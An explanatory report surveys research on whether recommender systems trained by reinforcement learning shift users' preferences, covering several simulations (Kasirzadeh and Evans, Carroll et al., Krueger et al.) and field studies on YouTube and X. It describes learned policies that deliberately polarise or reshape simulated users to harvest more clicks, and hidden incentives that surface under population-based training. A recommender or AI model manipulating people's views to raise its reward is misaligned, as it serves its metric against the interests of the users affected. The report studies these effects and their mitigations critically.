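It learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each record s and action a. The estimate is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can for the rest of the session. After each post it revises the estimate:

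$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new record, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the one calculated from the latest step.

A right-wing post usually gets no click from a left-wing user, so r is usually 0. But if the post leads to records that many clicks followed in earlier sessions, the term with the maximum is large, and the estimate for showing the post rises. Over many sessions, these updates pass the value of later clicks back to the posts that made them more likely.

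Commercial recommenders more often use *deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network replaces the table. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular method because it provably approaches the best policy with enough training. A neural network might have learned a harmless policy only because it failed to find one that earned more reward.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

After training the program, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 sessions with each user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. In the first quarter of the session, it showed the two left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and their clicks revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing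 users.

The centrist serves as a natural control. Nothing the program shows can change this user's click probabilities, so tampering has no benefit, and the program recommended posts according to the centrist's existing preferences. If a general quirk of the training had caused the run of unpopular posts, the run should have appeared here too.

The program also used the same three-phase strategy on users it had not encountered before, including an extreme left-wing user who initially clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of the others. This suggests that the program had learned a general way of responding to click records, although the new users followed the same polarisation rule as the old ones.

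Strictly, the definition of exploitation requires comparing the program with a second one, trained where posts have no effect on users. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead compared theirs with two simpler recommenders. Exploitation is still a good inference, because if users' preferences were fixed, showing a long run of right-wing posts to someone already identified as left-wing would only lose clicks.

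One of the two simpler recommenders chose at random throughout. The other chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to whichever source had the best click rate so far, earning about as much reward as the trained program. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still produced the tampering policy run after run.

But the baseline also polarises partisan users by accident, because about a third of its ten random posts come from the side they oppose. With the illustrative factor of 1.1, it would lift the strong left user from 40% to about 55% before settling on left-wing posts. The similar totals therefore suggest that deliberate tampering gained little over the accidental kind. They don't show that a recommender could have reached a similar total without polarising anyone.

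### Do opposing views push people apart?

The program could learn to polarise its users only because the simulation included a rule that allowed them to become polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a 2018 field study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. They describe their version as greatly simplified.

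*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022) that builds on their work, compares Bail's study with a 2021 experiment by Levy that seems to contradict it. Levy gave Facebook users an incentive to "like" partisan news outlets and found that exposure to the other side reduced polarisation. Sparr points out that both results can be true because they concern different kinds of polarisation. Bail's study measured *ideological* polarisation, the distance between people's opinions on issues, while Levy's finding was about *affective* polarisation, the dislike and distrust people feel towards the other side.

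*Short term exposure filter bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization* describes four later experiments that tested recommendations more directly, with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube and stocked with real YouTube videos. The researchers offered people either balanced or slanted recommendations and found limited effects on their opinions. They were testing whether slanted recommendations make people more extreme, so the result doesn't directly contradict the rule about opposing posts. But it does make it harder to believe that a session as short as 30 posts usually changes anyone's politics much.

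Feelings may change more readily. Science Media Centre Spain published a comment by the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi on a field experiment that re-ranked people's feeds on X. When hostile political posts were ranked higher, people felt colder towards the other side, and when they were ranked lower, people felt warmer. The shift was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", which Quattrociocchi compares to roughly three years of ordinary change. So ranking can influence people, but this experiment varied how hostile the posts were and measured feelings, whereas the simulated rule concerns which side a post comes from.

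The simulation also treats a change in clicking as a change in opinion, a step that none of this evidence covers. Its rule changes only how often people click on posts from their own side, and Kasirzadeh and Evans state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Someone whose views had hardened might well click on more partisan news, but she might also get fed up and read less of it, and then the recommender would have lost reward by polarising her.

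The experiment therefore supports the claim that if some sequence of posts makes people click more later, a standard learning algorithm can find it from click counts alone. It can't provide evidence on whether right-wing posts have this effect on real left-wing readers, because its users were simulated. If opposing posts made real users less partisan and less inclined to click, the same algorithm would be rewarded for avoiding them.

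### A second simulation, with a different result

Sparr's thesis is a useful test because it changes both the learning algorithm and the rules for users. Each of his simulated users has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content. Let d be the position of a post minus the user's belief. The post then moves the belief in proportion to

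$$d\,(1 - d^2).$$

A post at a distance of 0.3 pulls the user towards it because 0.3 × (1 − 0.09) is positive, while a post at a distance of 1.2 pushes her away because 1.2 × (1 − 1.44) is negative. Sparr thus keeps the repelling effect of opposing views but adds an attraction towards views near the user's own. His users can also lose patience and leave, and the recommender receives a penalty of 1 when one does.

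Sparr trained several recommenders with a form of deep Q-learning and tested them on 1,000 users for up to 500 posts each. The recommender most like Kasirzadeh and Evans's earned a point for any click. It first inferred each user's politics and then mostly recommended posts that matched, and users' beliefs shifted slightly. Users gathered around a moderate left and a moderate right position. Sparr says this could be called more polarised because the average distance between users grew, but fewer of them held extreme views. The recommender's click rate was 60%, compared with 61% for a hand-written baseline that sampled each user's tastes and then kept recommending their favourite kind of post.

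A separate recommender was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and it drove users to the two extremes. It often showed milder posts first, which built the engagement that made users easier to influence, and then showed extreme ones. Sparr had designed this reward to encourage manipulation, so the result shows that the algorithm could shift beliefs when doing so increased its reward, but not that a reward for clicks alone leads to tampering.

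The recommender that earned a point for any click probably left people's beliefs largely alone because of how Sparr modelled clicking. The chance of a click depends on how close a post is to the user's belief, and the best possible match is about as good for a moderate as for an extremist, so making users more extreme doesn't make them easier to please. The click rates fit this explanation. After moving its users to the extremes, the polarising recommender got clicks on 59% of its posts, no more than the recommender that mostly left beliefs alone. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, polarised users click more often than they did before. Sparr's thesis therefore doesn't reproduce their result, but it doesn't refute it either, because his recommender had little to gain by changing its users.

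The thesis also weakens one technical argument for the original experiment. The proof that Q-learning approaches the best policy assumes that the program's record contains everything relevant to what happens next. Sparr notes that recommenders generally violate this assumption, because users have states that clicks don't reveal. In the original experiment, the same six counts could come from a user who clicked eagerly from the start or from one who began to only after a run of opposing posts. The program still learned an effective strategy, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it was the best one.

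Some later work has focused on steering people deliberately. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) uses a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to manipulate opinions in a simulated network of users. The reward depends directly on how close users' opinions are to a chosen target, so the program doesn't have to learn that changing people is useful. A closer replication would keep the click reward, the five users and the polarisation rule, and change only the learning algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggested trying to reproduce their findings with deep Q-learning, which would also make the experiment more like the recommenders that companies use.

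## Do other simulated recommenders shift users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy?

Two other simulations also shifted users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, and neither relied on users reacting against opposing political posts, as the news simulation did. In one, by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender moved simulated users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. In the other, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), recommenders changed both users' interests and the mix of people using the service, even though each recommender learned only to predict the next click.

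### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues published their simulation in 2022, two years before the paper that introduced Bob and the cooking game. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways. The catalogue covers every direction evenly, so differences in the amount of content don't make some tastes easier to serve than others.

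At each step the recommender chooses one of six feeds, each centred on a different direction, and the user must pick an item from it. Her chance of picking a particular kind of item is proportional to

$$(\text{its share of the feed}) \times e^{\beta \cos(\text{angle})}.$$

The number β sets how consistently she follows her own taste. At β = 0 her taste would not affect her choice. At β = 1 she is about 7 times as likely to pick an item that exactly matches her taste as an equally common item in the opposite direction, and at β = 4 about 3,000 times as likely.

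The researchers made β depend on where a user is on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If users pick from a feed that contains every direction equally, the formula gives an average engagement value per item of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. The feed is the same, but the user at 270° rarely picks something she doesn't much like, much like the earlier listener who wants dance music every Friday. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), uses the example of making users more predictable to illustrate manipulation.

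The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. After seeing a feed, a user expects future feeds to contain even more of whatever was common in it. If one kind of content is twice as common as another today, she expects it to be eight times as common later. She then rates each preference θ′ that she might adopt next:

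$$V(\theta') = 0.9\, r(\theta) + 0.1\, r(\theta').$$

Here r(θ) is the engagement she expects from future items under her present preferences, and r(θ′) is the engagement she expects under the new ones. The higher V is, the more likely she is to adopt θ′. She therefore gives most weight to what she already likes, but is pulled slightly towards whatever would be convenient to like. A recommender that fills her feed with one kind of content makes that kind convenient to like. If she comes to like it for this reason, she has formed an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts to the options available.

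### Where each recommender took the users

All the users start near 130°, which is 50° from the lower peak and 140° from the higher one. Carroll and colleagues compared how these users changed under three recommenders. One showed random content, a short-sighted one maximised engagement at the current step only, and the third used reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.99.

Under the random recommender, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards the nearer peak at 80°. The reinforcement-learning recommender pushed users the other way and gathered them around 270°, where they were most predictable. The short-sighted recommender pushed in the same direction, but less strongly. Because it chose feeds only for immediate engagement, this shift was a side effect rather than a way to increase later engagement.

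The reinforcement learning recommender got more engagement, an average total of 7.49 per user compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender. But users would have rated the content poorly by their original preferences. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have moved to 270°, but about −0.77 to one whose preferences are still at 130°.

### Penalising departures from trusted changes

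Since engagement can't reveal this problem, Carroll and colleagues also score the same items by the user's starting preferences (θ₀) and by the preferences she would have developed under the random recommender, which they call *natural* ($\theta_t^{\text{rnd}}$). Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who knew all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a random feed as a stand-in for having no recommender.

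The penalty is the gap between what an item is worth to the user now and what it would be worth by these trusted preferences. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the value of the item she picks at step t, judged by preferences θ, and let ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The recommender then maximises the sum over all steps of

$$r_t(\theta_t) - \nu_1\big[r_t(\theta_t) - r_t(\theta_0)\big] - \nu_2\big[r_t(\theta_t) - r_t(\theta_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

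Collecting terms turns this into

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, r_t(\theta_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(\theta_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(\theta_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

So the penalised recommender serves a weighted average of three versions of the same person: who she is, who she was, and who she would have been. The researchers gave the three equal weight. They then tested each recommender on 1,000 simulated histories, with these results:

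| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty had the highest engagement and the lowest sum of the four. It scored lower by natural preferences than by starting preferences because users left alone would have drifted towards 80°, almost directly opposite 270°. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to both baselines.

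The drop in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company that cares about engagement would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. The lower figure is also below what the short-sighted recommender achieved with no penalty. The short-sighted recommender's engagement rose when the researchers added the penalty. It never plans for total engagement, so changing its objective can raise the total by accident, and the researchers call its behaviour under the penalty somewhat arbitrary.

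The high sum for penalised reinforcement learning is weaker evidence than it seems, because that recommender was maximising the sum. The separate columns are more informative, and they show a drawback. The penalised recommender's items suited users' starting preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving preferences that users no longer had. The formula allows this because the "gap" can be negative, in which case the recommender gets a bonus for content that users would have preferred at the start.

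Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody should want a recommender that actively keeps people's preferences from changing. They intend the penalty as a cautious default for designers who can name a few changes they trust but can't list all the good ones. The penalty therefore also applies to good changes that aren't on the list. A music app that taught a pop fan to enjoy difficult jazz could lose reward because she would have hated the later lessons before her tastes changed.

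### Estimating the shift before deployment

A designer would want to know how a recommender will change users' preferences before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues tried to learn this from records a platform would already have of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked. They generated 10,000 such histories of ten steps each and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them.

At each step the network estimates the user's next preferences. The choice formula uses this estimate to predict what she will pick from the next feed, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a feed, have the network simulate the user's pick, add both to her history and repeat. They average many of these simulated runs to estimate her likely future preferences. A variant of the method first infers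 a user's probable starting preferences from her later choices, then estimates how her preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start.

The network estimated preferences on held-out histories almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It still worked adequately when the researchers gave it a moderately wrong version of β, but larger errors made its estimates worse.

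The network was less accurate for unpenalised reinforcement learning, the recommender it was most important to evaluate. It estimated the score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09, and the sum at 8.91, when the true sum was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, at 14.87, so a designer choosing between the two would have chosen correctly. But a designer who had only the unpenalised recommender, and checked whether its estimated score by natural preferences was below zero, would have missed the problem.

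The network was more successful for training recommenders. The researchers trained recommenders entirely on users that the network generated, then tested them on the "true" simulated users. With the penalty, the sum was 15.52, close to the 16.05 from training directly on the true users. Without it, the sum was 3.36.

### Changing listeners or losing them

The users in this simulation can't leave, but users of a real service can, which gives a recommender another way to raise its score. Suppose a music app has 100 listeners who each play one session a day. It pleases the 50 jazz lovers 40% of the time and the 50 pop fans 90% of the time, so on an average day it pleases 65% of its listeners. That figure would rise to 90% if the app converted every jazz lover to pop, or if it annoyed every jazz lover into cancelling.

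Krueger and colleagues treat changes in a user's interests and changes in who uses the system as *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm changes the data it later receives. The first is *concept shift*, because the same person now responds differently, and the second is *covariate shift*. Users would care about the difference, because a jazz lover who cancels still loves jazz and can look for it elsewhere, while one whose taste has changed may not miss it.

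This difference may show up in a total even if it doesn't in an average. The app has 90 pleasing sessions a day after converting the jazz lovers, but only 45 after driving them away, which is fewer than the 65 it began with. An app that earns reward for each pleasing session would therefore have an incentive to keep its jazz lovers, unless new pop fans replaced them.

In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, new users always replace those who leave. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and she is more likely to belong to a type that is more loyal to the service. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article she will click on and puts an article at the top of the page. Her type's loyalty then rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article. Her type's interest in that article's topic also rises a little, and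 the simulation rescales the type's interests so that the others shrink.

The rule for loyalty represents people's tendency to seek out services that suit them. The rule for interests loosely represents the *illusory truth effect*, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. The researchers call the set-up an extremely crude representation of reality.

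After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the entire audience. Types that liked what they saw came back more often, so the recommender got more training on them. It was not penalised for losing the rest, since the simulation always supplies another user. A rise in its accuracy could therefore come from better predictions, changed interests or the loss of users who were hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues could separate these causes only because the simulation records each type's interests and loyalty directly.

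### How short-sighted recommenders came to look ahead

Each of these recommenders learned only to predict the current click and received no reward for anything later. The experiment tested whether changing the training method, but not the measure of success, could make a recommender behave as though it were planning to change its audience.

They tested *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst with duplicates of the best. They used 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the audience, and compared their accuracy every ten steps. A recommender that had made its audience easier to predict could score well, and the method would then copy it.

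Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall. Because more accurate recommenders might have larger effects anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training had changed both the audience and its interests more, but below 60% they had changed both less. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the effect.

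A simpler test shows how this can happen. A program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. A program that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, they often cooperated. The programs still learned only from immediate reward, but the process that selected among them could favour those whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

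Even without such selection, a short-sighted Q-learning program, with a discount factor of 0, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated just as it was receiving the benefit of having cooperated before, and it therefore overestimated the value of cooperating. This result needed a specially chosen starting point, and without one the program always learned to defect.

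Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough training and capacity. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to make a recommender safe by giving it a horizon of one step, because the incentive to change people may still exist, and an engineer could reveal it by adding a selection stage that seems unrelated to horizons.

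The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a program's cooperation then goes to whichever program arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although programs in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

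The remedy failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how far or how fast the audience shifted, and without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method is unsuited to this case because the 20 audiences become increasingly different, so a recommender that has learned to serve one audience is then given another that needs something different.

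### Language models as users

In these simulations, users change according to an equation written by the researchers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 simulate the user with a language model instead. The model receives a description of a person and a list of items, then picks or rates items as that person might.

Simulating users with language models doesn't automatically allow for changing tastes. Wanyan, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*, observe that most such simulators give each user a fixed profile. A recommender can't learn to change a user whose profile is fixed, so a harmless result in such a simulator would be weak evidence about the recommender's incentives. Wanyan and colleagues let the simulated user's behaviour evolve with her history and report a closer match to actual users.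 Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, similarly criticise current language-model users for responding realistically in the short term but not capturing fatigue, mood and shifting preferences.

*SimUSER* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people grow easier to please. Its recommender showed 50 language-model users only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages, the users rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to rate action and horror more highly over time, particularly after more than 20 pages, and generally gave lower ratings to very different genres. A service with a narrow catalogue would benefit from users who come to prefer what it has.

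This experiment improves on the earlier simulations because no equation made the ratings rise. But language models learn from text written by people, including text about how familiarity breeds liking, so the simulated users may have been imitating a well-known effect. They may also have rated action films highly because their recent history was full of them. *SimUSER* describes the result as a successful reproduction of the exposure effect and calls for more validation on other data. The recommender followed a fixed rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learning program would discover the strategy.

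In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation with recommenders that keep learning. They built 5,000 simulated shoppers from Amazon records for office products and 20,000 from records for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper chose an item and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results. The language model periodically rewrote each shopper's profile to reflect recent choices, while keeping the original profile as an anchor.

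The study tested whether the range of products on offer would narrow. It narrowed less with *generative* recommenders, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece, than with conventional ones, which score items individually. A narrower range could make people easier to serve, but the study doesn't measure whether it does. Its simulated shoppers must choose something from every list, so they can't show a change in satisfaction by refusing. The simulation also anchors each shopper to who she was at the start, which limits how far she can drift.

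### What simulated users are evidence of

In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) define user simulation as building an agent that can simulate every action a given user may take when she attempts a given task with a given system. They point out that simulation lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly and test systems that nobody has deployed, which live tests generally don't allow. This is an advantage when the system might manipulate people. They also value simulators for making researchers state their assumptions about users.

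The crucial assumption here is how preferences respond to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will have this property. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built their news simulation so that shift occurs. In both cases, as in the political-news simulation, the learner shifted users in a way the experimenters had made possible, which isn't evidence that real people can be shifted in the same way.

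Simulations with other assumptions give different results. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) varies how heavily a recommender relies on what users have liked before. Heavier reliance makes a simulated population more polarised and radicalised under one assumed set-up, and less so under another. In KuaiSim, the simulator behind *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), too much similar content bores users and makes them end the session early. A far-sighted recommender there has an incentive to offer variety, whereas the one in the circle simulation had an incentive to concentrate everyone's taste in one place. The users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* can drift back to their original opinions, an assumption based on the psychological idea of hedonic adaptation. If tastes usually behave that way,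 a recommender would have to keep influencing people to hold them at 270°.

The comparisons between training methods are more reliable than the sizes of the shifts, because each method is tested on the same users. The comparisons still depend on the set-up, though. Krueger and colleagues found their pattern only when the mix of users was roughly even at the start and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

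Fitting simulated users to real behaviour would reduce the experimenters' discretion. Zhang and colleagues calibrate their simulated users' inner states against interaction logs. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) goes further and trains a model to infer from each user's history how she will respond to a new item. The model is then frozen, and its predictions serve as the reward for training a recommender. Each recommendation is added to the user's history, so her later responses can depend on earlier ones. A recommender trained this way could learn to make simulated users easier to please in a way that nobody programmed. Researchers would then still have to find out whether real people would change in the same way or the model was wrong.

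Ordinary logs may not show whether a recommender has changed a user's preferences. Suppose a listener plays more pop after her app has filled her feed with it for a month. She may have come to like pop, or she may be choosing from a list with hardly any jazz on it. The choice formula in the circle simulation accounts for what was in the feed, but it gives the right answer only if β is right. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that different preferences can produce exactly the same choices. A more direct test would be to offer her an even mixture of music for a week. If she still passes over the jazz she used to choose, her taste has probably changed.

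## Do deployed recommenders make real users easier to please?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that commercial recommenders already change real people in much the way that the simulated recommenders changed simulated users. Social media algorithms typically maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they already like. A system can more easily find items that a predictable person will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

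The passage explains why an algorithm might gain by changing people, but it gives no direct evidence that any algorithm has done so. Zach Freitas-Groff, who quotes it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones do. He argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so the gain would be tiny compared with the noise in the data and the gain from showing people what they already want to see. He also points out that a recommender can raise later clicks without changing what anyone wants. For example, someone who is recommended a new YouTube channel may watch more of its videos simply because she now knows about it.

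### What would count as evidence

A music company could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning its listeners to a recommender that plans far ahead or a short-sighted one for a year. It could then play both groups the same songs for a month. If the far-sighted recommender's listeners skipped fewer songs, and were still skipping fewer at the end of the month, that recommender would probably have made them easier to please.

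Playing the same songs matters because otherwise a recommender that had only become better at choosing music would seem to have changed its listeners. The company would also have to account for people who cancelled. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, an audience could become easier to predict because the unpredictable users had left. The comparison with a short-sighted recommender helps show whether planning caused the change. For example, a system that ignored the future might also show extreme videos, because they may get clicks immediately, and any effect on people's tastes would then be a side effect.

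New information and habit are harder to rule out. A listener might skip fewer songs because she has learned about more singers, though the company could introduce both groups to the same singers before the final month. She might also have got into the habit of opening the app whenever she boards a bus, and let songs play without liking them any more than before. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and trace this to the platforms' assumption that what people do reveals what they want. The company would therefore need to ask listeners what they want to hear, as well as count their skips.

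### How far ahead do companies' systems plan?

YouTube changed its main target around 2011–2012 from click-through rate to watch time and session length, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). But a recommender can still pursue watch time one video at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, reports a test on YouTube's homepage of a system that accounted for effects beyond the next video.

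Their system learned to predict the long-term value of each video if the user clicked on it. In simplified form, training moved each prediction towards

$$\text{engagement now} + \gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c} \times (\text{predicted value of the next visit}).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times of two consecutive visits, γ is the discount factor, and c sets how quickly the value of later visits shrinks. Suppose one video brings 12 minutes of viewing and a next visit worth 15, while another brings 10 minutes and a next visit worth 20. If the next visit counts for 90% of its value, the first video is worth 25.5 and the second 28, so the system ranks the second higher even though people watch it for less time.

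If the next visit is worth more, the calculation gives the second video the same credit whether it introduced the user to a good channel, left her more satisfied, or changed her tastes. Reducing clickbait was one reason for exploring longer horizons, and Ie and colleagues mention learning about a user's interests and improving satisfaction.

The researchers ran the system for three weeks on a small fraction of YouTube's traffic and compared it with a production system that optimised immediate engagement. Users of the new system spent significantly more time engaged per session. This shows that planning ahead can increase engagement on a real platform, but the researchers measured only behaviour, so we can't tell whether the system served users better or changed them.

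Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, came closer to describing an effect on users themselves. The New Statesman reports her saying of another YouTube algorithm, Reinforce, that "we can really lead the users towards a different state". The magazine found the remark sinister, but Chen may have been using "state" in its technical sense, which includes a user's viewing history and so changes with every video. The magazine also describes Reinforce as an attempt to expand users' tastes. Users with broader tastes might be easier to keep engaged, since more of the catalogue would suit them, but they wouldn't necessarily be more predictable, which Russell's argument requires them to be.

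Facebook used reinforcement learning for the narrower decision of whether to send or drop each possible notification. *Horizon* (2018) describes the company's platform for building such systems, which it used to make notifications more relevant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a system trained by deep Q-learning replaced an earlier one for some notifications and raised both activity and meaningful interactions. The survey adds that reinforcement learning has no advantage over ordinary prediction if the user's present state doesn't help predict the next one. But a notification can affect the next state without changing the user's tastes. Someone who has had six notifications today may ignore the seventh, and a system that learned to hold it back would be planning ahead.

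The Pinterest scheme from 2026 comes closer to rewarding changes in users, because it gives credit when they adopt uses outside their established interests. A user who starts using the site for gardening may already have been interested in it, or may have become interested because the site kept showing her gardens. The reward is the same either way, so the company would need a separate experiment to find out which had happened.

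### Seven weeks with X's algorithm

The strongest recent evidence that a commercial feed can change what people think comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned them to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, or to X's algorithmic feed, which adds posts from other accounts and reorders everything. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

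Of these, 1,206 used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. Each number below is the difference between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on their original feed, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
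|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and hostility, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any outcome. In raw numbers, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed.

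These are changes in opinion, which the researchers measured by asking people directly. Random assignment makes it likely that the algorithm caused them. But someone can change her mind about an investigation because she has read new arguments or claims about it, without wanting anything different, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a change in what she wants.

The study also provides only indirect evidence that the effect lasts. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that, after seven weeks with the algorithm, even a user's chronological feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it otherwise would have. This lasting change to the feed could explain why turning the algorithm off didn't reverse anyone's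 views, since people would have kept seeing those posts. Following an account expresses a preference of some kind, and showing everyone identical posts afterwards could have revealed more about it.

The rise in engagement doesn't show that people became easier to please either. X's algorithm chose posts that averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed, so people may have used X more because the posts were more engaging. Nobody tested whether the people whose opinions moved most also became more responsive. The opinion shift may have been a by-product of what X promotes, which Gauthier and colleagues say can depend on its owner's preferences.

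People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who stayed with the default, for instance in how much they like to be in control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences they didn't record.

### A reminder to go to bed

Another large experiment shows how easily one could mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, for which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a reminder appeared in a user's feed, so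 each user received at most one boosted video.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week in 2022, the first group used the app 14.75% *more* in the small hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had learned about an interest these users already had. It had been showing some of them little celebrity content, so it had few chances to detect that they liked it. Their response to the reminder gave it new data, and it adjusted their feeds. In support, the researchers found that the categories that gained most tended to be those celebrity fans already saw a lot of. If this account is right, the app got better at serving users' existing tastes, and a company that looked only at the rise in viewing could wrongly conclude that the app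 had changed those tastes.

They also split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommendations played}.$$

The second part is a rough measure of how easy people are to please, and it rose in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better choices within each category, so that someone who likes comedy now gets funnier comedy. They admit the reminders might instead have strengthened people's attachment to the app, but note that viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, didn't change.

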